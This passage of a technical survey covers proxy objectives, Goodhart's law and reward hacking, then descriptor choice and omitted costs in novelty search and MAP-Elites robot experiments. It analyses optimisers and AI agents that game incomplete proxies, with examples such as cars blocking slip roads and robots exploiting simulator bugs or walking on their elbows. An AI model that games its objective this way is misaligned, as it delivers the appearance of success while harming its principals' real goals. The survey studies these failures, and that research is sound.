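In the example, the sensitivities are $e^{-x}$ for speed and $e^{-y}$ for gentleness. Optimising speed raises utility while speed has the higher sensitivity and lowers it afterwards. The theorem holds if each sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and budget are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the budget needed to increase an attribute by one unit never gets close to zero.

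Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a related result for an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality. The agent puts too little effort into any aspect that the evaluation leaves out. They call this inevitable, but the resulting loss can be small. Suppose two aspects are equally valuable and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation covers only one aspect, and the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true objective, it splits its effort 80 to 20. Total quality is then only 5 per cent below the best possible. Even an agent that ignored the second aspect would lose only 29 per cent, because quality in this model can't fall below zero.

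Wang and Huang also assume that effort on one aspect never improves another. This assumption fails for Holmstrom and Milgrom's complementary tasks, and it failed when novelty search produced evolvability without measuring it.

### Holding attributes still or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the optimiser has to keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the proxy equals the utility when those attributes are fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is hard to do in practice because there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. Penalties for unlisted side effects are attempts to approximate the rule. MAP-Elites could apply it exactly by rejecting any new solution that makes an unmentioned attribute worse, but the designer would have to measure that attribute, so it would no longer be omitted.

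The second remedy is to update the proxy during optimisation. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an optimiser might greatly reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. The designer then can't guarantee any result better than switching the optimiser off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces an omitted attribute only when this is needed to increase the proxy. The designer includes the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy, lets the optimiser move a short way, and then chooses again. Each step raises utility until the top $J + 1$ sensitivities are equal.

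The slow, gentle robot starts with a sensitivity of 7.4 for speed and 0.14 for gentleness, so the designer names speed. At the balanced design, which here is also the best possible state, both sensitivities are 1 and the designer should stop. With more attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee the best state only by combining the remedies, so that at each step the designer names the most and least sensitive attributes and the optimiser holds all the others still. The guarantee also requires a concave utility and a convex budget, which roughly means that each further increase in an attribute adds less utility and uses more of the budget.

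To update the proxy, the designer needs much less than a complete specification, but has to know which attributes matter most at the current state, including those the proxy leaves out.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out how often an incomplete proxy can be optimised without limit and never lower the score on the true objective. They study policies, which are rules by which an agent chooses its actions. A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true objective.

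Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never has a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. In this setting, an omission is safe if everything omitted is worth no more in total than any single thing included.

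In most environments, if the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The argument is simplest for an agent that can choose between policies at random at the start. With an unhackable proxy, some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. By choosing between these two with different probabilities, the agent can get every level of reward in between. Any other policy therefore matches one such mixture on the proxy and one on the true reward. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one measure and lower on the other, which makes the proxy hackable. The two measures must therefore rank all policies the same way. Considering only policies that already score well on the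 proxy doesn't relax this requirement.

If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists. The proof doesn't show that a particular designer's proxy is unhackable. A hackable proxy need not lead to a bad result, since the optimiser may never find the policies that would cause trouble. But Skalse and colleagues note that simple behaviours with a low proxy score and a high true reward can be a problem. If the optimiser finds these early, the designer may come to trust the proxy, and the true reward can then fall as the proxy score rises.

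### Correlation under strong selection

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how people choose proxies in practice. A designer pictures some ordinary behaviour, called the base policy, and picks a score that goes with good results there. The paper requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

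In their traffic simulation, the true objective is a short total commute and the proxy is average speed. When cars drive normally, a higher average speed means a shorter commute. But when the team optimised average speed, self-driving cars blocked the motorway's slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely and the cars behind them never arrived. In another simulation, of pandemic policy, the proxy differs from the true objective only by leaving out the political cost of lockdowns. The base policy had a true reward of −12.3. Optimising the proxy lowered it to −29.6, while training on the true reward raised it to −2.7.

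Correlation under the base policy does provide some protection. For any policy $\pi$ that stays within what the base policy sometimes does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the gains over the base policy, in standard deviations. The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the states and actions that $\pi$ produces differ from those of the base policy. The remedy is to penalise this difference during optimisation. With the best form of penalty, the pandemic policy reached −10.2, slightly better than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition of hacking and proves that a proxy repaired with feedback can avoid it.

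The bound also applies to picking designs from a random sample, if choosing a design counts as a single action. Keeping the best fraction $p$ by proxy score gives $\chi^2 = 1/p - 1$. The figures below assume normally distributed proxy scores and a correlation of 0.8. The last column also assumes that the proxy and true objective are jointly normal.

| Designs kept | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Expected true gain if jointly normal |
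|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best half | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Best tenth | 1.75 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Best hundredth | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

A true gain is no longer guaranteed once selection keeps only about the best tenth. With stricter selection, a loss is possible even at a correlation of 0.8, though not inevitable. In the jointly normal case, the true gain keeps growing as selection tightens.

Extreme values largely determine which of these columns is closer to the truth. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the proxy as the goal plus an error and study what happens to the goal as the proxy score becomes very high. If the goal and error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal rises without limit. For instance, if the goal has variance 4, the error has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the expected goal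 eventually rises by 0.8 for each unit of proxy score.

The result reverses in their example of a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose extreme values are fairly common. A very high score then almost always comes from a large error. In that example large errors also go with low values of the goal, so the expected goal falls to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise describes how optimising the proxy becomes useless and then harmful as the error becomes heavier-tailed relative to the goal. How the error and goal depend on each other also matters, and in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example this dependence makes the goal fall faster with a somewhat lighter tail.

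A simulator bug could plausibly produce heavy-tailed error, because most robot bodies gain nothing from it and a few gain a great deal. Mouret and Clune's fast robots one cube thick may be among those few. Physical trade-offs such as speed against energy usually produce less extreme values, because motors have limits.

A small error in the score can still lead to a large loss. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy matches the true reward except that it adds a small reward for reaching an intermediate goal, one twentieth of the reward for the final goal. The agent can collect the small reward continuously but the large one only rarely, so the policy with the highest proxy score stays at the intermediate goal.

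Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that specifying a safe proxy for a highly capable AI system would take an impractical amount of information. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the merit of one outcome doesn't help predict the merit of another. This is too pessimistic for robot gaits, since similar gaits tend to have similar merits, though a version of the theorem covers groups of similar outcomes. More useful here is their result that, however little information the designer can give, some proxy optimised to some degree will beat the uninformed starting point, provided some policies that look equally promising at the start are better than others. A proxy that would be ruinous under strong selection can therefore still be useful under weak selection.

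### What carries over to diversity search

All these results assume an optimiser with one score. For MAP-Elites, *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) and *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) prove results about how long it takes to find solutions that are good by the given fitness, but there appear to be no theorems about attributes outside the fitness. Applying the earlier results to diversity search is therefore an inference.

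The inference is fairly safe within one cell, because the task there is to maximise a single fixed score, as *Accelerated Quality-Diversity through Massive Parallelism* (2022) also defines it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem then needs only one extra condition, that it is always possible to gain a little fitness by giving up some of the omitted attribute without moving the solution to another cell. If this holds, the fittest solution in the cell has that attribute at its minimum, by the same argument as before.

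Skalse and colleagues' condition becomes easier to satisfy because solutions compete only within a cell. The fitness does no direct harm if it agrees with the true objective within each cell, even if the two disagree about solutions in different cells. The result about randomised policies also matters less, because the six-legged robot had a finite number of possible controllers and the archive stores individual controllers rather than mixtures of them.

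The cells can also limit the damage if the descriptor includes the quantity that the fitness rewards. For example, the robot that trades gentleness for speed has speeds from −2 to 4, which can be divided into six cells one unit wide. The next table compares three searches, assuming that every design uses the whole budget and that novelty search spreads evenly over the range.

| Search | Designs it ends with | Mean utility | Best utility |
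|---|---|---:|---:|
| One score, speed | The fastest | −54.6 | −54.6 |
| MAP-Elites, fitness is speed | The fastest in each cell | −15.1 | −2.0 |
| Novelty search on speed | An even spread | −10.3 | −2.0 |

MAP-Elites still fills each cell with the fastest, harshest design it can find, but speed can vary by only one unit within a cell. The harshest design therefore fills only the last cell, and a designer who inspects the archive can choose the balanced one. This protection disappears when the fitness isn't part of the descriptor. The six-legged robot experiment used foot contact as the descriptor and distance as the fitness, so the descriptor didn't limit the distance within a cell. Every cell could in principle sacrifice as much gentleness for distance as a single-score search would.

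The theorems on pushing a proxy to its limit assume a fixed score, so they don't apply directly to novelty search. *Novelty search* notes that the same individual gets different scores in different generations. If the search spreads evenly over the reachable behaviours, the loss from an omission is closer to an average over those behaviours than to the worst case. The assumption that every design uses the whole budget favours novelty search, though. The method doesn't reward efficient designs, so it may keep robots that are both slow and harsh.

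Selection is probably weaker in each cell of MAP-Elites than in a search that uses all its evaluations to improve one score. Cully and colleagues used 20 million evaluations to fill about 13,000 cells, or roughly 1,500 per cell. That is still strong selection, because if the candidates were independent draws and the correlation were 0.8, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound wouldn't rule out a loss of more than ten standard deviations for the best of 1,500. Candidates actually descend from earlier winners, so selection is probably even stronger.

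### Questions to ask about an omitted attribute

Before a run, a designer can ask whether the omitted attribute shares a resource with something the search rewards. In Mouret and Clune's soft robots the shared resource was space, because a cube made of bone can't also be muscle, so selecting for speed was bound to reduce stiffness. For MAP-Elites, the useful question is whether a solution could gain fitness by losing some of the attribute while staying in its cell. If it couldn't, the main danger is drift, which the theorems barely cover.

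If the two do compete, the next question is how bad the omitted attribute can get. A robot can't use more energy than its motors draw at full power for the whole trial. If the owner would accept that much, leaving energy out will waste some electricity but can't ruin the robot. Impact forces are more worrying because a simulator may allow footfalls that would break a real leg. The relevant limit is the worst value the simulator allows, which can be much worse than any the designer has seen on a working robot.

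The strength of selection determines how close the search gets to that floor. A short run with many cells may stop while the attribute is still improving, and a long run with few cells is more likely to reach the harmful part of the trade-off. A designer who extends a run should therefore recheck any omitted attribute that competes with the fitness and has a low floor.

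## Choosing a descriptor: experiments on alignment with the objective

The designer has to choose a descriptor before those questions arise. Most of the experimental evidence on how to choose one comes from simulated mazes, where it is easy to swap descriptors and count the runs that reach the exit.

### Mazes and two-legged walkers

In Lehman and Stanley's mazes, a neural network steers a robot with six sensors that measure the distance to nearby walls and a rough compass that points to the exit. A robot solves the maze if it finishes within five units of the exit. The search for progress rates each robot by its final straight-line distance from the exit, so it favours robots that drive into dead ends near the exit. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran a search that chose parents at random.

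| Maze | Novelty search | Search for progress | Random parents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not run |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than choosing parents at random. (A later passage of the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3, which doesn't change this comparison.) Novelty search did far better, although it too used only the robot's final position.

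The opened maze shows that a descriptor can work in one setting and fail in a slightly different one. Going back to the search for progress would not have helped, since its 2 successes in 100 are not significantly different from 5.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did not need significantly more evaluations to find the exit of the closed hard maze when they used a much longer descriptor. They ran the test because they expected critics to object that a longer descriptor would make the search hopeless, since the number of possible behaviours grows exponentially with the number of measurements. They recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per trial, which gives a descriptor of 400 numbers, so two robots that reached the same spot by different routes now counted as different. Their explanation for the result is that NEAT starts with small networks, and chaotic wandering usually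 takes a large one, so the search finds simple, regular routes first.

The two-legged walker is a harder problem because the network has to coordinate six joint movements and senses only whether each foot is touching the ground. Lehman and Stanley recorded the walker's position every second because the timing of steps is essential to walking. If the robot fell, they filled the remaining entries with its last position.

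Over 50 runs of each method, the best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best gait from the search that rewarded distance. About 80 per cent of the novelty runs found a gait with a repeating stride, while more than 40 per cent of the distance runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. This is good evidence that novelty search can work well outside mazes. But Lehman and Stanley tried only one descriptor on the walker, so the experiment doesn't show how much the fourteen earlier positions contributed.

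### Differences that a descriptor should ignore

Lehman and Stanley's advice was to group behaviours together unless doing so hides stepping stones, but they gave no precise definition of a stepping stone. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, replaced the idea with a probability. Let $D_K(x, y)$ be the chance that genome $x$ has $y$ as its descendant after $K$ generations of mutation alone, without crossover or selection. The chance that the descendant has fitness $f$ is then

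$$D_K^F(x, f) = \sum_{y \,:\, F(y) = f} D_K(x, y)$$

where $F$ is the fitness function. Two genomes have the same prospects if this probability is the same for every $K$ and $f$. Whether a descriptor should separate them depends on those prospects.

| | Same prospects | Different prospects |
|---|---|---|
| **Same descriptor** | Saves effort, because exploring both would be redundant | Makes the search smaller but may hide the better genome |
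| **Different descriptors** | Wastes effort on exploring both | Lets the search tell them apart |

Kistemaker and Whiteson tested this on an artificial problem in which they could work out the prospects. A genome is four points on a 100 by 100 grid, all starting in the same corner. A mutation can move a point by up to three squares along each axis. The goal is to get the first point to the opposite corner, so the other three are irrelevant. With all four points in the descriptor, 29 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million evaluations. With three points, 21 failed. With only the relevant point, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average.

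They then folded the grid along the diagonal from start to goal, so that a point at (20, 70) had the same descriptor as one at (70, 20). By symmetry, the goal is equally easy to reach from either point. The average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal reduces the number of descriptor values by just as much, but it pairs squares near the start with squares near the goal. The goal then has the same descriptor as the starting corner, so reaching it doesn't count as novel, and only 6 of 70 runs did so. A smaller behaviour space is therefore useful only if the descriptor merges solutions with similar prospects of leading to the goal.

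Merging neighbouring squares into larger blocks never helped, because novelty search already gives little reward for landing next to an earlier solution. It hurt performance once the blocks were wider than the largest mutation. Performance dropped between block widths of 2 and 5 with mutations of up to three squares, and between 5 and 10 with mutations of up to six. The search cannot distinguish solutions within the same block, so it can leave a large block only by chance. Lehman and Stanley's grids over the hard maze fit this pattern, since only the two coarsest slowed the search noticeably.

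In realistic mazes nobody can compute a genome's prospects, so Kistemaker and Whiteson compared two descriptors, the robot's final position and its positions at eight moments during the trial. They assumed that robots with similar final positions have similar prospects. They also measured how closely the seven earlier positions correlated with the last one, because dropping them makes little difference if the correlation is strong.

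In the hard maze the correlation was high, and the two descriptors performed equally well over 70 runs. In the medium maze the correlation was lower, and final position alone performed better. Both results fit the theory. They also suggest that Lehman and Stanley succeeded with 400 numbers for a different reason, namely that most of those numbers were nearly redundant in the hard maze.

The results from a third maze, shaped like a star, did not fit the theory. Its correlation of 0.55 was only slightly higher than the medium maze's, so final position alone should have worked better than the eight positions, but it worked much worse. Kistemaker and Whiteson found that many robots got stuck in the star's narrow corridors, so very different controllers had almost the same final position. They suspect that the whole route affects what a robot's offspring can do. If so, the theory still holds and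 their assumption about final position was wrong, but they leave open the possibility that the theory is incomplete.

The theory is more useful for explaining results than for designing descriptors. As Kistemaker and Whiteson point out, a designer who could compute the prospects of every genome would already know which genome was best. The theory also defines prospects by fitness alone. Suppose two gaits are equally likely to have fast descendants, but the descendants of one will use twice as much energy. The two gaits have the same prospects, so the quickest way to find a fast gait is to give them the same descriptor. A designer who cares about energy would have to replace $F$ with the true objective, and the two gaits would then need different descriptors. The most efficient descriptor for reaching a stated goal can therefore be incomplete, because it is efficient partly by ignoring differences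 that don't affect that goal.

### Two descriptors in harder mazes

Designers often want variety that doesn't help the search. For example, someone who wants robots with different numbers of legs can't expect a new number of legs to improve walking. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) studied how a descriptor's degree of alignment with the objective affects quality-diversity algorithms. They used a maze and four descriptors: the robot's final position, its full path, half of its path, and the direction it faced. Poorly aligned descriptors often slowed the discovery of adequate solutions, but the maze was too easy to show whether they could prevent it.

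*Quality Diversity* reports the follow-up, which added two much harder mazes that the team called gauntlets. Each has four routes to the exit, and each route is a chain of smaller mazes about as hard as the original. The time limit is so strict that a robot can't back out of a dead end and still finish. The routes in the symmetric gauntlet are about equally difficult, while the asymmetric one has some easier routes and is easier overall.

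The experiment used the two descriptors at the extremes of alignment: final position, and the direction the robot mostly faces in each fifth of the trial, which has 1,024 possible values. The team ran five algorithms with each descriptor:

- novelty search;
- novelty search with local competition;
- standard MAP-Elites;
- a version of MAP-Elites that prefers novel parents;
- the version of MAP-Elites with a second place in each cell.

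They also ran four algorithms that used both descriptors and one that used only fitness. With 20 runs of each algorithm on three mazes, there were 900 runs in total. They measured how far each search got along the four routes of a gauntlet. They also calculated each search's QD-score with direction as the descriptor, regardless of which descriptor the search had used.

| Descriptor used by the search | Progress through the gauntlets | Direction QD-score, small maze | Direction QD-score, asymmetric gauntlet | Direction QD-score, symmetric gauntlet |
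|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Worse than fitness alone | Near the maximum with local competition | Similar to final position | Lower than final position |
| Final position | Better than fitness alone | Well below the best | Similar to direction | Joint highest with local competition |
| Both | Better than fitness alone | Near the maximum for three of the four algorithms | Highest | Joint highest |

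Every search that used only direction made less progress than the search that rewarded only fitness. In the symmetric gauntlet, four of the five found no solution in any run, and the fifth, MAP-Elites with a second place in each cell, found two in 20 runs. Every search that used final position, alone or with direction, did better than the fitness-only search. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2016) also concludes, from a difficult maze, that quality-diversity search with an unaligned descriptor can't find the best solutions once the problem is deceptive enough.

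The QD-scores are more surprising. In the symmetric gauntlet, searches that used final position collected a better set of directions than searches that looked for new directions. A robot that faces north and then east scores well only if it also gets through the maze, and the searches for new directions seldom found robots that could. In an easy maze, they found enough of these robots to collect the better set.

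Coverage was misleading even in the small maze when standard MAP-Elites used direction as its descriptor. The maximum QD-score there is 1,024,000, which requires every cell to hold a robot that reaches the exit. Most runs scored between 950,000 and a million, but three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000 despite filling every cell. Many of the robots in those three runs had only driven around inside the main trap, each facing a different sequence of directions.

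### Searching with both descriptors at once

Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality*, proposed using an aligned descriptor to solve the problem and an unaligned one to collect the variety the designer wants. In the most successful version, the algorithm rewards each robot separately for a new final position, for a new sequence of directions, and for finishing closer to the exit than robots with similar directions. It ranks robots by Pareto dominance instead of adding the rewards up, so a robot ranks highly if no other robot does at least as well on all three rewards and better on at least one.

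The MAP-Elites version keeps two grids, one for each descriptor, and takes half of the parents from each. A new robot competes separately in both, so one that loses its place in the direction grid can still survive in the position grid as the best robot to reach a certain spot. This preserves some lines of descent that a single grid would end.

Combining both descriptors into one long list would be simpler, but a grid over that list would need too many cells. If final position also had 1,024 cells, two separate grids would need 2,048 cells in total, while a combined grid would need more than a million. Novelty search has no cells to fill, so it could use the combined list, but the team didn't test that.

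*Quality Diversity* reports that the version with three rewards was among the best by QD-score in all three mazes. In the symmetric gauntlet it tied with local competition on final position, but its score rose sooner. However, in that maze, novelty search and local competition with final position alone got significantly further along the routes than any of the four methods that used both descriptors. A designer who only wants to solve the problem is therefore better off with the aligned descriptor alone.

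The team also suggests a way to check alignment before committing to a descriptor. The first step is to run a search for fitness alone. If it solves the problem consistently, an unaligned descriptor will probably be enough. If it doesn't, the next step is to run novelty search with the proposed aligned descriptor, which should at least beat the search for fitness. The test is sensible, though it requires two sets of full runs and can't detect incompleteness, because it measures only fitness.

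### Scoring a search by a descriptor it did not use

*Gaining Insight into Quality Diversity* (Auerbach, Iacca and Floreano, 2016) scored every search on all four of the 2015 descriptors, whichever one the search had used. It ran twelve variants of five algorithms 30 times each on four versions of a maze, or 1,440 runs in all. It confirmed an earlier finding that novelty search does best with well-aligned descriptors, while MAP-Elites does relatively better as alignment gets worse. This would be expected if the fitness in MAP-Elites partly makes up for a descriptor that gives no guidance. The gauntlets show that fitness can't do so when it is itself deceptive.

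Searching with the descriptor of interest did not always give the best results on that descriptor. In one maze, MAP-Elites was better at finding successful robots with different full paths when its descriptor covered only half of the path.

Auerbach and colleagues also scored the algorithms by counting only the cells that contain a robot that reached the exit. The usual QD-score adds up fitness, so a robot in a dead end near the exit adds almost as much as one that gets out. The two scores sometimes ranked the algorithms differently, and a search could lead on QD-score while finding fewer kinds of successful robot. Feiden and Garcke (2023) likewise found that QD-score is a poor guide to whether a given set-up will solve a maze. A designer who compares descriptors by QD-score alone may therefore choose the wrong one, even when reaching the exit is the only goal.

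### Deriving a descriptor from the task

Hand-picked descriptors reflect what the designer already believes about a task. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to reduce this dependence. The designer lists the groups of things in the task, such as robots, walls and a charging station, together with the attributes of each that can change. A program then builds the descriptor in four steps:

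1. At every moment of the trial, it records the size of each group, the average of each attribute, how spread out each group is, and the distances between groups.
2. It takes the mean and the final value of each of these features, and adds the length of the trial.
3. It rescales the results so that each varies by about the same amount across the population.
4. Optionally, it gives more weight to features that are more informative about fitness.

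The team tried this on three tasks for groups of simulated robots. In one, the robots had to escape through a gate that closed soon after the first robot went through. In another, they had to share a charging station that held one robot at a time, and in the third, three predators had to catch a prey. The program produced descriptors of 21, 21 and 27 numbers, while each hand-made descriptor had four. Every search that used a descriptor rewarded fitness as well as novelty.

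Across 20 runs of each method, all of these searches reached higher fitness than a search for fitness alone. The hand-made descriptors did better than the weighted derived ones in the gate and charging tasks by a small but statistically significant margin, though the team saw no clear difference in how the best robots behaved. The derived descriptor therefore looks like a good choice for a designer who knows little about a task.

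But it doesn't solve the problem of omitted attributes, because the program can use only the attributes the designer has listed. In the charging task, Gomes and colleagues listed each robot's energy level, and the average level was the feature most informative about fitness, which is unsurprising because fitness rewarded survival and stored energy. In the gate task they didn't list energy, so no feature recorded it directly.

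The weighting can also greatly reduce the influence of a listed attribute. Each feature's weight is 0.25 plus its mutual information with fitness, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In the gate task, whether the gate was closing at the end had an average mutual information of 2.37, so its weight was about 2.6. A feature that revealed nothing about fitness would have a weight of 0.25. Because the algorithm squares the weighted differences when it computes distance, an equally large difference in that feature would count about one hundredth as much. If the designer cares about something that the fitness function doesn't measure, this method will tend to give it little influence.

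### How much detail to record

The results on long descriptors seem to conflict. Lehman and Stanley used 400 numbers without harm, and Gomes and colleagues used more than twenty with little loss. But in Kistemaker and Whiteson's grid problem, just six irrelevant numbers, two for each extra point, made 29 of 70 runs fail.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the number of independent things a descriptor records is what matters. A robot's position at one moment largely determines where it can be at the next, so 200 positions contain far fewer than 200 separate facts. The three irrelevant points on the grid moved independently of one another and of the point that mattered, so each multiplied the number of behaviours to explore. Lehman and Stanley also used a different algorithm, NEAT, which is biased towards simple networks, while the grid experiment used a plain genetic algorithm without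 that bias. None of these studies ran both algorithms on both kinds of descriptor, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the algorithm and how much from the descriptor.

Generic descriptors record the most detail. They cover everything the robot's sensors and motors did during the trial, so using them requires no knowledge of the task. Gomes and colleagues argue that this creates an unnecessarily large behaviour space with little connection to the task, and results that are hard to interpret. Their own experiment shows a milder form of this trade-off between broad exploration and relevance to the task. Without weighting, the search explored the derived features most evenly and spent time in a region that all the other methods neglected, whereas weighting concentrated it on regions of high fitness. Weighting never lowered performance, but it raised fitness significantly only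 in the charging task, so the extra exploration without it did not reduce fitness much.

The star maze shows the opposite danger, because final position hid differences there that the search needed, even though it is about as well aligned a descriptor as anyone has found for mazes. A designer who is unsure can start with a few numbers closely related to the goal, then check whether solutions with the same descriptor have very different offspring or routes. If they do, extra detail is probably worth adding, although in MAP-Elites each extra number multiplies the number of cells to fill.

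### Omitted costs in these experiments

All of this evidence concerns whether a search reaches the exit, walks far, or scores well on the given fitness. It provides little information, even indirectly, about omitted parts of the objective. In the mazes of *Quality Diversity*, the robot always drives forward at a constant speed, which leaves little room for controllers to differ in energy use. Lehman and Stanley compared network sizes between search methods, not between descriptors, and Cully and colleagues judged their alternative descriptors only by walking speed.

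Auerbach and colleagues came closest to testing an omitted penalty. They expected some robots to get through the maze by sliding along walls or bouncing between obstacles, so in two of their four versions a robot stopped for good as soon as it touched a wall. This made avoiding contact part of the task. They compared QD-scores in these versions but did not report how often robots touched walls in the versions that allowed it.

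A direct test would need descriptors that are about equally well aligned but record different things. The hard maze provides such a pair, since Kistemaker and Whiteson found that searches using final position and searches using the eight-point path solved it about equally fast. Counting wall contacts in the successful runs would show whether the choice of descriptor affects this undesirable behaviour, which neither descriptor records.

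## Detecting what the measures left out

Researchers seldom make counts of that kind. Most of the omissions on record were found because somebody noticed an odd result and looked at what the robot was doing. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered 32 stories of surprising results from people who run evolutionary searches, and many are of this sort. They chose the best from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how omissions appear but not how often they occur.

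### Walking without feet and gripping with a disabled gripper

Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites on a six-legged robot, with foot contact as the descriptor and distance as the fitness. They thought the cell for zero contact on all six feet could not be filled, but MAP-Elites filled it. When they watched the video, they saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

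Both measurements were correct. The descriptor covered only the feet, so elbows on the ground counted as no contact, and nothing recorded which way up the robot was. The gait could be useful, since a robot with broken feet might still get home on its elbows. But an upside-down gait could damage the depth camera fixed on top of the physical robot. The camera also supplied the speed estimates, and Cully and colleagues report that these could be wrong by several metres when damage made the robot flip over.

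The team noticed this gait because they had expected its cell to be empty. A gait that kept each foot down for a quarter of the time and rested on the elbows for the remainder would land in a cell that everyone expects to be full, so nobody would have a reason to watch it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gait in a simulated humanoid, again with foot contact as the descriptor. Such simulations usually end a trial when the robot's torso drops below a set height, and the researchers removed that rule to see what a quality-diversity search would find. The humanoid fell over at once and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground. The height rule had kept such gaits out of earlier archives, although neither the descriptor nor the fitness included posture. A designer who changes a rule like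 this to save computing time may therefore expose an omission that was previously harmless.

The disabled gripper comes from an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues, which Lehman and colleagues describe. MAP-Elites searched for ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the gripper so that the arm could not open or close it, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the search found a fast sweep across the table that drove the box against the closed fingers and forced them open. The fingers then held the box firmly, and the arm could carry it to a wide range of positions.

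The search looked for variety in where the box ended up and accepted any way of getting it there. This is a valuable discovery for someone who needs a broken robot to move boxes, but it defeated the experimenters' purpose in disabling the gripper. It could also be harmful if repeated blows wore out the fingers, because the goal included no limit on force.

### Unmeasured energy and impact

Quality-diversity experiments that leave out energy and impact are easy to find. *Quality and Diversity Optimization* (2017) compares algorithms on another six-legged robot, with distance walked in three seconds as the fitness and foot contact as the descriptor. *Robustness for Free* (2023) searches for gaits for a soft robot made of five cubes. The fitness is speed, and the descriptor records how much the body squashes and rocks. Squashing a soft body presumably takes energy, so the descriptor may loosely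 track energy, but it doesn't reward using less.

No study of novelty search or quality-diversity search appears to report how much its solutions' energy use or impact increased because the search ignored them. Researchers do know that both matter. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts motor torques from the fitness on its walking tasks. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) includes high contact forces in its descriptor because they can damage the robot.

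The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021) trained four-legged robots with and without an energy term in the reward. Without it, every controller made the robot tap its feet rapidly on the ground, which wasted energy and would not work on a real robot. This supports the prediction that energy use gets worse when a search rewards only movement, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in an archive, where each gait competes only with others in its cell.

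Cully and colleagues had a related problem with their robot arm. In control experiments without a MAP-Elites map, the search began with random joint angles, and the arm often hit itself. One collision was unlikely to break it, but hundreds could wear out the gearboxes, because each motor keeps pushing for a while before it detects that it can't move. With 210 of these runs to do, the team simulated each posture first and gave a low score to any that made the arm collide with itself. The main experiment didn't need this step because they had already excluded those postures from the map. They avoided the damage because they knew how their motors behaved, and neither the descriptor nor the fitness would have revealed the risk.

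### Simulator errors as an omitted attribute

A designer usually wants a gait that works on a real robot, but the search sees only the simulated one. The accuracy of the simulation is therefore an omitted attribute of each solution. Write the simulated score as

$$f_{\text{sim}}(x) = f_{\text{real}}(x) + e(x)$$

where $f_{\text{real}}(x)$ is the score that controller $x$ would get in reality and $e(x)$ is the simulator's error. A search that selects for $f_{\text{sim}}$ gains as much from a centimetre of error as from a centimetre of walking.

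Lehman and colleagues describe an example from Cheney and colleagues' work on soft robots. To save computation, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced bodies of only a few cells, and the long steps let their undersides sink into the ground before the simulator registered the contact. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. The energy this added made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground, until the team increased the damping, set a minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

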